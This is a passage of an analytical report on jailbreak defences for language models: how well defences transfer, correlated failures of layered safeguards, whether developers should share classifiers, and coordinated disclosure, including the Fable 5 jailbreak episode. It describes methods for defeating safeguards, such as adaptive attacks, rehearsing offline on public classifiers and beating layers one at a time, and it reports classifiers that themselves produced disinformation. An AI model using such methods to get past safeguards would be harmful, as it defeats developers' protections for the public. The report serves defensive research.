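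A defence that makes one model safer can make another less safe. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, applied 11 fixed defences to six open models and measured the share of plainly unsafe requests each model accepted without a jailbreak. Adding an example refusal lowered that share on three models and raised it on the other three, including Mistral 7B, where it rose from 28% to 35%. An instruction to put safety first lowered it from 18% to 7.5% on a DeepSeek model but raised it from 7.5% to 26% on Llama 3.1 8B.

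Only one of the 11 defences, which has the model examine each request before answering, produced a large improvement on all six. It also made the models fully refuse between 17% and 81% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 8% or less without it.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) provides weaker evidence of the same kind. Rewording each prompt before it reached the model cut the ASR from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 50% to 60% on Mistral 7B. The increase on Mistral is two extra successes in 20 attempts, scored by a judge with known faults, so it may well be noise. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* covered six models and ten languages, and found that the success of simple defences depended on the language as well as the model.

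### A test for model-independence

To justify calling a defence model-independent, researchers would need to tune it separately on several source models and move each version, unchanged, to several targets. The targets should include other developers' models and both larger and smaller ones, since *AEGIS* found such large differences between them. For each pair, a useful measure is the share of the protection that survives the move:

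retention = Δ(*s*, *t*) / Δ(*t*, *t*)

Here *s* is the source, *t* is the target, and Δ(*t*, *t*) is the ASR reduction from tuning the defence on the target. In the invented example above, defence 1 lowers C's ASR by 15 points, and defence 2, the better choice for C, lowers it by 25. Moving defence 1 from A to C therefore retains 60% of the benefit. Researchers should report the worst target as well as the average, because an attacker can choose which model to use.

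The full test would combine several comparisons, each of which can expose a different failure.

| Comparison | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| An untuned version of the same defence | Protection that has nothing to do with the tuning |
| Static attacks and harmful requests absent from the tuning | A defence fitted to one benchmark |
| Attacks adapted to the defended target | Protection that disappears once attackers know about it |
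| Attacks adapted to the defended source, then sent unchanged to the target | A weakness that the shared defence gives to both models |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | General reluctance to answer |

Adaptive attacks are the most demanding part of testing, but leaving them out can make a weak defence look sound. Google's researchers argue in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that an attacker who knows which defence is in place will probably optimise against it. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best static attack on each of several defences for Qwen3 4B succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack. The gap was 20.1 points on that model but 11.5 on Llama 3.1 8B, so testing adaptive attacks on only one model wouldn't be enough.

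In the *MixAT* experiments, attacks developed on one defended model worked unusually well on another with the same defence. This is why attacks adapted to the defended source matter. None of the studies of moved prompts tested them, though they are the closest to what an attacker would use if many companies adopted the same published prefix.

A defence would pass if it kept most of its protection on every target, against both static and adaptive attacks, without refusing many more harmless requests than before. Helm and colleagues' transfer experiment and its controls took about 1.5 million model calls and cost about $1,000, so an academic group could afford the static part. Researchers could save money on the adaptive part by starting with the target where the defence looks strongest and stopping if it fails there.

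## Should developers share a defensive layer or keep their safeguards different?

Some defences still partly work when a developer copies them to another model, so several companies could adopt the same one. That would save work and help the companies with the weakest safeguards most. But an attacker who found a way past the shared defence could use it against every company that had adopted it. Whether weak safeguards or a shared flaw is the greater risk depends largely on how many safeguards the attacker has to beat.

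### Any one model or every layer

Suppose that four developers each have a safeguard that a given attack beats with probability 0.1. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that the attack beats at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.1)<sup>4</sup> = 0.34

and the chance that it beats all four is 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 10,000. If all four developers use the same safeguard, the attack beats either all of them or none. The chance that at least one model falls drops to 0.1, but the chance that all four fall rises to 0.1. The expected number of models that fall is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 either way.

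Sharing a defensive layer makes failures rarer, but each failure affects more models. Keeping safeguards different does little to stop someone who needs dangerous help from only one model, because that person has no need to beat the others. It protects better against a published jailbreak that thousands of people could otherwise use on every model at once.

The arithmetic is different for two layers inside one system, such as a classifier and the model's own refusals, because an attack has to beat both. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the exact formula:

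P(both fail) = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ √( p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) )

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the chances that each layer fails, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each layer fails with probability 0.1, both fail with probability 0.01 when their failures are independent, 0.055 when the correlation is 0.5, and 0.1 when they fail on exactly the same attacks. At a correlation of 0.5, the second layer stops 45% of the attacks that beat the first, while an independent layer would stop 90%.

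Whether safeguards fail independently matters more as layers are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. The paper concludes that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different cases from the others to a more reliable one that fails in the same cases.

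Variety is therefore worth most among the layers that an attacker must pass, and much less among models that an attacker can choose between.

### Search costs and unequal strength

The figure of 0.34 assumes that the attacker tries each attack on all four models, which takes four attempts. An attacker who pays per attempt needs ten on average for a first success, whether the safeguards are independent or identical. Beating all four models, however, takes about 40 attempts if the safeguards are independent, ten for each model. If the developers share a safeguard and the attacker knows it, 13 are enough, ten to find the attack and three to reuse it.

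A shared safeguard may also attract more attackers. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) called the extra risk to popular software the "monoculture penalty". Popular products are more attractive targets, and infections spread faster when most machines run the same program. An attacker could likewise justify a much larger search for attacks on a classifier that guards four companies' models than on one that guards a single model. This would raise the 0.1 that the simple calculation holds fixed. Defenders also save effort, since one repair to a shared layer fixes all four systems.

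Real safeguards also differ greatly in strength. Suppose an attack beats each of the four models independently, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

| Change | Chance that at least one model falls |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| One of the two strongest models becomes unbreakable | 0.55 |
| The weakest model improves from 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.21 |

Perfecting one of the best safeguards hardly reduces the risk, but bringing the worst one up to an ordinary level removes more than half of it. This assumes that all four models can give equally dangerous help.

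Today's leading models are at least as uneven as this example. FAR.AI's static attacks included hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of them and none for the other two, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in its weakest domain at $24. For now, strengthening the weakest models seems more urgent than adding variety among the strongest.

### The argument about Windows

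Computer security had a similar debate 20 years ago. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that most of the world's computers had the same weaknesses because they ran the same operating system. Windows then made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. Worms such as Slammer could spread between machines because their targets were so predictable.

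Geer and colleagues distinguished between redundancy and variety. A spare machine protects against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that works on the spare too. They wanted governments to make society less dependent on Microsoft. The trade association that published the report was not neutral, since it had already warned about software monopolies during the American antitrust case against the company. But the argument doesn't depend on who published it.

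Bradner (2004) called the warnings "accurate but irrelevant", doubting that anyone could act on them. An organisation with operating systems from ten unrelated vendors would expose only about a tenth of its machines to any one attack, but there weren't ten vendors, and finding more than three would be nearly impossible. The same objection applies to AI, where only a few companies make the most capable models.

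Schneier, who co-wrote the original report, later had second thoughts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he pointed out that the Storm worm had infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still had different firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. Variety was also expensive, and a single system that experts had locked down could be safer than two that less skilled staff had set up. Because a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part, adding a second kind of machine also gives attackers a second set of flaws to try.

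The Storm worm example gives some support to a common layer, because it suggests that systems can share one component without all falling to the same attack. The point about expertise may be even more relevant, since a small AI developer that builds its own classifier for the sake of variety may build a bad one.

The US Air Force planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports that participants in a workshop for the Air Force separated attacks by the kind of mistake they exploit. They concluded that a standard setup protects against attacks on badly configured machines, because experts can configure it well once, but makes attacks on bugs in the software itself more damaging, because every machine has the same bugs.

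The workshop recommended going ahead with the standard software and adding artificial variety to it. Windows Vista could already arrange its memory differently on each machine, so an attack written for one arrangement would usually crash the program on another instead of taking it over. But even a crash can be serious in a military system, and the participants had no principled way to measure how much variety a set of machines had.

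Randomising a safeguard in the same way would probably help less, because attacks on software bugs often depend on the exact position of data in memory, while a jailbreak in ordinary language doesn't depend on how a model arranges its internals. Retraining the same classifier from a different random start might still help somewhat. Chang and colleagues' small language models shared fewer failures when they came from separate training runs, even on identical data.

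### Programs that different people wrote

Developers might hope that their safeguards will differ simply because their teams work separately. Engineers tested a similar hope with N-version programming, in which several teams each write a version of the same program and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They weren't allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases.

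Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right result more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared errors came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways.

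AI coding agents have the same problem. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs, written in three programming languages by five coding agents using a variety of models. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

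Variety still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, majority voting cut the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the groups never failed. A chain of safeguards can do better than a vote, because one layer is enough to block a request, while a vote needs two correct programs out of three. But the programs were tested on random inputs, whereas an attacker searches for the rare input on which every safeguard fails and can then reuse it.

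The shared errors in both experiments arose without shared code, because parts of the task were difficult. Safeguards face the same risk, since some harmful requests are harder to recognise. Language models may add another source of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they process information in similar ways.

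These findings concern general tasks, and safeguards may behave differently. If safeguards follow the same pattern, they could become more alike across developers as models improve, even if no one decides to share them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a related danger within a single company, where using one model to write, defend and test software can leave the same flaws undetected at all three stages. A developer that used one model to write its training attacks, screen its users' requests and grade its tests would run the same risk.

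### Good choices that combine badly

Sharing can also be harmful when nobody is attacking. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies a mathematical model of two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate remaining on its list.

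If both firms use the algorithm, the second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it had made its own, equally accurate ranking, its favourite might have been someone other than the algorithm's first choice. Under fairly general conditions, that person would be better on average than the algorithm's second choice, because an independent ranking adds information that a copy doesn't. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when the algorithm is only somewhat more accurate than the firms' own rankings, both firms can have good reason to use it even though both would do better if neither did.

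Developers could make the same kind of mistake if each chose the most accurate classifier available without considering what the others used. The comparison is loose, though, because the loss in the hiring model arises from two firms being unable to hire the same person, and safeguards don't compete for anything like that. Even in hiring, the harm may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there.

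Researchers have also created variety deliberately, by training groups of image classifiers, known as ensembles, together and penalising them when the same altered picture would fool more than one, so that attacks would transfer less easily within the group. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reviews the wider research on ensembles. It notes that independent members are hard to obtain, that measured diversity is only a rough guide to accuracy, and that an attacker who finds a property common to all the members can beat the whole group with no more effort than beating one.

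This kind of training also requires one team to control every member. A company could do it with the layers of its own system, but competitors would have to give each other access to their safeguards. Deliberate variety therefore looks more practical within companies than between them, and its calculated benefit is also larger there.

### Three kinds of common layer

Developers could share a standard, a set of training data or a finished classifier, and these carry different risks.

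FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is an example of a shared standard. Timm and colleagues define it as having reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that none of the listed jailbreak techniques, in any known or easily found combination, reliably produces usable help with a cyberattack or a weapon capable of mass casualties. Developers can choose how to meet the standard. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's written reasoning and internal activity, filtering requests and answers, and training the model to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, but two companies could follow all of this advice and still have very different safeguards.

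The main argument for the standard is that it requires only what some companies already do. Anthropic and OpenAI have used layered safeguards in their products since 2025, and Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of those companies' current systems to more than a year of improvement. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. This would directly address the unequal strength of safeguards by putting pressure on the developers whose models an attacker would choose.

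Passing the standard would still be fairly weak evidence of safety. The first version covers only static attacks, and FAR.AI considers failing more informative than passing. A fixed minimum could also become too weak as models become more dangerous. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard, but GovAI notes that there is no agreement on how safeguards should strengthen as models become more capable.

Other organisations offer shared testing methods without setting a common level of protection. MLCommons (2026) has published a method for classifying and testing single-message jailbreaks. UK AISI proposes a five-step process in which each developer first states the requirements its own safeguards should meet. This makes evaluations more orderly, but developers can meet their requirements even if they set them low.

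Shared training data would help companies that have seen few attacks, but it could also give everyone the same blind spot if the collection left out a type of attack. It should still leave more variety than a shared classifier, because every copy of a classifier has the same weaknesses. If classifiers behave like Chang and colleagues' models, those that companies train separately on the same data will differ in some of their weaknesses.

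A finished classifier is the easiest layer to adopt, because anyone can download one, such as Meta's Llama Guard models, and put it in front of almost any chatbot. Many such safeguards don't adapt readily to new models or types of attack, according to *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025). But the benefit can be large. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven defences on Vicuna 7B, an older open model that an automated attack could jailbreak 74% of the time. A classifier with 8 billion parameters cut this to 3%, while none of the other six defences brought it below 65%.

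All seven defences together allowed 2%, which was not significantly different from the rate for the classifier alone. One good classifier was more useful than six defences that worked in different ways, and a developer without one would gain a lot by borrowing it.

### Rehearsing on a public classifier

Attackers can download the classifier just as easily. They can then test as many prompts as they like on their own computers and send only the best one to the real system. The developer sees none of the failed attempts, as with attacks refined on a source model.

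*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives some idea of how much this helps, because its attackers could check prompts against the classifier as they searched. The 3% comes from one of those attacks, which assembled prompts from a fixed set of sentences. Another attack, which used a language model to rewrite its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. So the classifier kept much of its value even when attackers could practice against it, but a developer who had tested only the first attack would have greatly overestimated that value.

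These were small academic attacks on an old model, and a determined attacker could search for much longer. Keeping a classifier private forces the attacker to search on the developer's own service, where the developer has a chance to notice. But privacy doesn't make a classifier safe, as UK AISI showed with its automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers.

Developers can also build safeguards to pass a known test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten safety classifiers and found a gap of 57.2 percentage points between results on public prompts and on new ones. The developers may have tuned their classifiers to well-known benchmarks, or the benchmark prompts may have been in the training data. Some of the classifiers also carried out requests they were supposed to judge, writing disinformation or guides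 to manipulating people.

If a standard decided who won government contracts, developers would be more tempted to build to the test. The Minimal Standard has some protection against this because FAR.AI can draw a new sample of combined techniques for each round, so memorising last year's prompts would help little. Developers could still train on the listed techniques and neglect others, much as R2D2 learned to resist suffixes but not rewriting. FAR.AI would therefore need to add new kinds of attack and ideally keep some private.

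### A shared minimum with different layers above it

Developers could share one defensive layer and each add a private one. The table compares this with the alternatives for four developers, assuming that every layer fails with probability 0.1 and that different layers fail independently.

| Arrangement | A given model falls | At least one model falls | All four fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer each, all different | 0.1 | 0.34 | 1 in 10,000 |
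| One shared layer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| Two layers each, all different | 0.01 | 0.039 | 1 in 100 million |
| One shared layer and one private layer each | 0.01 | 0.034 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two shared layers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |

Adding a second layer makes any single model safer, whether or not developers share that layer. With the mixed arrangement, the chance that at least one model fails is close to what it would be with two separate layers, and the cost is lower because the developers build one layer together. The mixed arrangement also makes a failure of all four models a thousand times less likely than sharing both layers would. These numbers are too optimistic, though, for reasons that also suggest how to build such a system.

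An attacker may be able to beat the layers one at a time. If two independent layers each let through 10% of attacks, 1% get past both, so a blind search takes about 100 attempts. An attacker who can solve each layer separately and combine the solutions needs about 20. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* cites a 2026 attack by McKenzie and colleagues that broke a series of safeguards this way. A public shared layer makes such attacks easier, because the attacker can find a way past it offline. Developers should therefore keep the upper layers private and avoid revealing which layer blocked a request.

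Layers that look different may also add very little. When the researchers removed the classifier from their seven defences and attacked the remaining six as one system, the attack succeeded 57% of the time, compared with the 47% predicted from testing each defence on its own. None of the four pairs of defences they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

Over-refusal also increases with variety, because a harmless request has to pass every layer. If two layers each block 5% of harmless requests, together they block 5% when they block the same ones and almost 10% when their errors are independent. Real defences did much worse. At least one of the seven refused 60% of a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and the assembled system refused 83%. On a second set, it refused 398 of 400. Few companies would build such a crude system, but the example is a good reason to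 add a few effective layers instead of many weak ones.

On this evidence, developers have most to gain from sharing a minimum standard and training data, while each trains its own classifiers and keeps them private. A company without a classifier should still install a public one, even though attackers can practise on it, because otherwise they would have no classifier to get past.

### Do real safeguards fail together?

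The value of any private layer depends on the correlation ρ, which researchers have rarely measured. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* is the most careful attempt so far, and it shows how easy the result is to misread.

The study attacked each of the seven defences separately and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through. Excluding the classifier, the correlations between pairs of defences ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. None was clearly higher than the 0.62 correlation between two runs of the same attack on the model with no defence. Most of the overlap came from differences in how hard the requests were, rather than from weaknesses the defences shared. Adjusting for request difficulty reduced the average correlation from 0.59 to 0.17.

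They also ran identical prompts through all seven defences. Some pairs now failed on exactly the same prompts, because four of the seven did hardly anything and returned the model's own answer to nearly every prompt. Anyone who measures correlation should therefore also test the undefended model, to tell whether defences share a flaw or don't work at all.

These results cover seven defences around two old open models. Chang and colleagues measured correlation across many more models, but all were small and had only refusal training. For commercial systems, FAR.AI's published totals can't show whether Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail on the same attacks more often than chance would predict. FAR.AI could settle this by publishing which numbered attacks succeeded against which models, without releasing the prompts.

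That wouldn't work for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because no attack in the test counted as a universal jailbreak on either. Correlations also become unstable well before failures reach zero. On Llama 2, where the automated attack succeeded on about 15 of 100 requests, the correlation between two runs on the undefended model varied from 0.17 to 0.50.

Butler and Finelli described the underlying problem for aircraft and spacecraft software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. When failures are extremely rare, experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently. Suppose two companies' safeguards each fail once in 100,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together once in ten billion attempts. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 30 billion attempts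 without a joint failure.

Testers can look for a shared weakness much more easily by starting with attacks that already work. They could take 30 different jailbreaks that beat one company's system and run them unchanged on another company's. If the systems failed independently, the chance of any succeeding would be about 1 in 3,000, so a single success would be strong evidence of a shared weakness. If all 30 failed, the testers could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten such jailbreaks work on the second system. UK AISI is well placed to run this test because it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and it could publish the result without showing either company the other's weaknesses.

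## Would coordinated disclosure of jailbreaks close shared gaps?

A jailbreak that gets past one company's safeguards may also get past another's, but the second company can act only if it learns about the attack. Software companies have had an organised way to share news of flaws they have in common since the late 1980s, and several groups want AI developers to adopt a similar system. Such a system would probably help developers block known cross-model jailbreaks sooner. It would help much less against unknown ones, and it couldn't repair open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

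### How software companies share flaws

Suppose a researcher finds a bug in code that a dozen companies use in their products. Publishing it immediately would let criminals exploit it before any company had a fix ready. Telling only one company would leave the other eleven exposed, and that company might do nothing. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports the bug privately, and every affected company gets a limited time to fix it, called an embargo. The researcher then publishes the details.

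The publication deadline matters as much as the secrecy before it, because it gives the company a good reason to fix the flaw and lets its customers eventually learn what was wrong.

When a flaw affects many companies, a neutral coordinator can contact them all. CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has done this since 1988. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) explains that CERT/CC receives reports, coordinates repairs among the affected companies, and publishes an advisory once the repairs are out. Embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, during which researchers could still tell other affected companies privately, and no company owned the finding or could suppress it forever.

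Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Both describe the problem from the perspective of people who have reported jailbreaks to developers.

### Where jailbreaks differ

Jailbreaks are easier to handle than software bugs in one respect, because a developer that runs its own model can update the safeguards for every user at once, while a software patch protects only the customers who install it.

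Jailbreaks are harder to repair than ordinary software bugs. A programmer can usually find and correct the lines of code that caused a bug, but no specific lines cause a jailbreak. The developer has to train the model or a classifier to recognise the attack, which may leave variants working and may block some harmless requests. After OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported in GPT-5.6 Sol, UK AISI still expected to find similar ones. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the American standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Developers should therefore expect reports to keep coming however many jailbreaks they fix.

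Publishing a jailbreak is also riskier than publishing a software bug. Details of a bug are of limited use to attackers once most customers have installed the patch, but the full text of a jailbreak still helps anyone looking for a variant that the repair missed. It may also work indefinitely on downloaded copies of open-weight models, which nobody can recall. For this reason, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, and let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a fixed period.

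### Blocking a class of jailbreaks from one example

A jailbreak report is more useful if the developer can use it to block related attacks as well as the exact prompt. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is possible in *Rapid Response*. They took one example of each of several jailbreak strategies and had a language model write many similar jailbreaks. They then fine-tuned an input classifier to block them all.

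This was the best of the five methods compared. It cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the strategies in the examples, and more than 15 for attacks that differed from them. A success rate of 60%, for example, would fall below 0.25% in the first case and below 4% in the second.

One well-documented report could therefore let a developer start training a defence. Because an input classifier reads only the prompt, variants generated at one company could also help train classifiers at others. The difference between the two factors is a reason for caution, though, because attackers will change a prompt once it stops working.

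Commercial repairs also appear most effective against the attacks that prompted them. Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6 Sol almost completely stopped the jailbreaks they were built to block, but neither result measures how well the repair blocks variants of those jailbreaks.

### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

Coordinated disclosure helps only if researchers have somewhere to send their findings. The table shows the main reporting options that Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026.

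| Developer | Route for an outside researcher | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) | Bounty programme | Anthropic must accept the researcher, who signs a confidentiality agreement that covers even repaired jailbreaks |
| Anthropic (cyber, Fable 5 only) | Programme open to anyone | No payment and no confidentiality agreement; the researcher may tell other developers, and may publish after agreeing the timing |
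| OpenAI (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) | Bounty programme | OpenAI must accept the researcher, whose confidentiality agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No promise of action and no place to describe the method |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | No stated process |
| Meta | None for jailbreaks | Its security programme excludes them |

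The confidentiality agreements cause the most trouble when a jailbreak works across models. A researcher who reports a jailbreak through OpenAI's bounty programme and then finds that it also works on Claude may not be allowed to tell Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous, and many researchers would rather stay silent than test it. The template that worked on nine models from five developers would have needed five separate reports, at least some to companies with no proper reporting channel.

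Developers have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret while it still works. That reason is much weaker once they have patched it, and it hardly applies to telling another developer whose users face the same danger.

Anthropic's two programmes show that looser terms are possible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the cyber programme is more open because of outside pressure after the American government's action against Fable 5, not because cyber jailbreaks are less severe. But the difference may be partly justified, because companies can patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, while instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous. That could justify keeping harmful answers secret for longer, but not preventing another developer from fixing its own model.

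Payment is also a problem. Anthropic has argued that some people may sell jailbreaks on a black market if no legitimate channel pays well, but its own cyber programme pays nothing.

### When nobody answers

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated response. The report included evidence that a model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction.

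A company may still act on a report it doesn't answer, as SpaceXAI may have done with Grok 4. But a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether the jailbreak still works for others, or when it would be safe to publish.

Lawyers may sometimes prefer that a developer not answer a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of known risks could help someone sue a developer for negligence. This incentive is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains any particular unanswered report.

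Personal connections give researchers only limited influence over developers. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, and Gleave knows people at others. The companies listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for repairs and don't promise to act. Researchers without those contacts have even less influence.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies on reporting tools inside its products instead. Google is partly right, because no single fix removes the underlying weakness. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that a developer can block much of a reported class quickly, as *Rapid Response* suggests. Good reports also help developers work on problems that take years to solve. Google's feedback buttons let a user label one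 bad answer, which is a poor way to explain a method that produces hundreds of them.

The main public change since August is a common scale for rating jailbreaks, released in November by the Frontier Model Forum, to which Google belongs. The scale may help Google and others agree on which jailbreaks are urgent, but it doesn't give outsiders a place to report them.

### The Fable 5 episode

The American government's reaction to one jailbreak shows what can happen without an agreed process. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government, which on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5.

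The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a source familiar with the company who said Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

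The government's account is different. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* cites White House adviser David Sacks as saying that the administration first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it acted reluctantly after he refused. It also cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, although the basis for that suspicion was unclear. If officials believed this, waiting for a normal embargo to end would have seemed dangerous.

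Amodei argued that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access to routine defensive work, which Fable 5 blocked only because of its wide safety margin.

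These results are strong evidence that withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers from getting this particular help. They are weaker evidence that the jailbreak itself transferred, because the other models may have answered an ordinary request. They also come from the company with the most to gain from them. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did examine the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

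Outside critics faulted both the government and Anthropic. Techzine called the jailbreak minor and the government's response excessive, though it admitted knowing little about the details. It also accused Anthropic of using the episode to write rules for the whole industry. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, took no position on the jailbreak's severity. When it was published, the severity was still in dispute and Anthropic was still describing the evidence as only verbal. The paper mainly criticized the government for having no standing process for judging how serious a jailbreak was.

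According to CyberScoop, the company reached an agreement with the Commerce Department after weeks of negotiation. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier.

This was nearly the reverse of coordinated disclosure. The government knew enough to act before the developer had agreed what the flaw was, and it restricted one company even though several companies' models could give the same help. Amazon and Anthropic had a private way to share such information. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose executive director told a congressional subcommittee eight days before the order that all six members had signed an information-sharing agreement (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). The agreement didn't prevent the crisis, whether or not Amazon used it.

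### Two scales for rating a jailbreak

After the episode, Anthropic drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Forum's similar scale followed in November. Both rate cyber jailbreaks on four measures: how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of task the jailbreak unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Graders can raise that level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

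The Forum scores each measure from 0 to 3 and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. As Tom's Hardware explains, capability gain again matters most and limits the effect of the other scores. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test this first version on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on this version before then.

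Suppose a specialist team spends months and a large computing budget finding a cyber jailbreak that works on models from four companies, then tells only those companies. With almost no effort, a novice can use the prompt to get expert-level help with many kinds of cyberattack, as if the models had no safeguards. The jailbreak would score roughly as follows on the scales.

| Measure | Anthropic's July draft | Forum's November version |
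|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 (top score) | 3 (top score) |
| Range of tasks | Top score | 3 |
| Ease of use | Top score | 3 |
| Ease of finding it, while secret | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of finding it, once someone posts it online | Top score | 3 |

If the prompt leaked, it would get the top score on every measure and count as critical on both scales. This matches one of Anthropic's own examples. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company gave CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disabled safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to an exercise familiar from common tutorials.

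Neither scale includes the number of developers affected, so the scores would be the same if the prompt worked on one company's models instead of four companies'. But that number determines how many companies need to know about the prompt.

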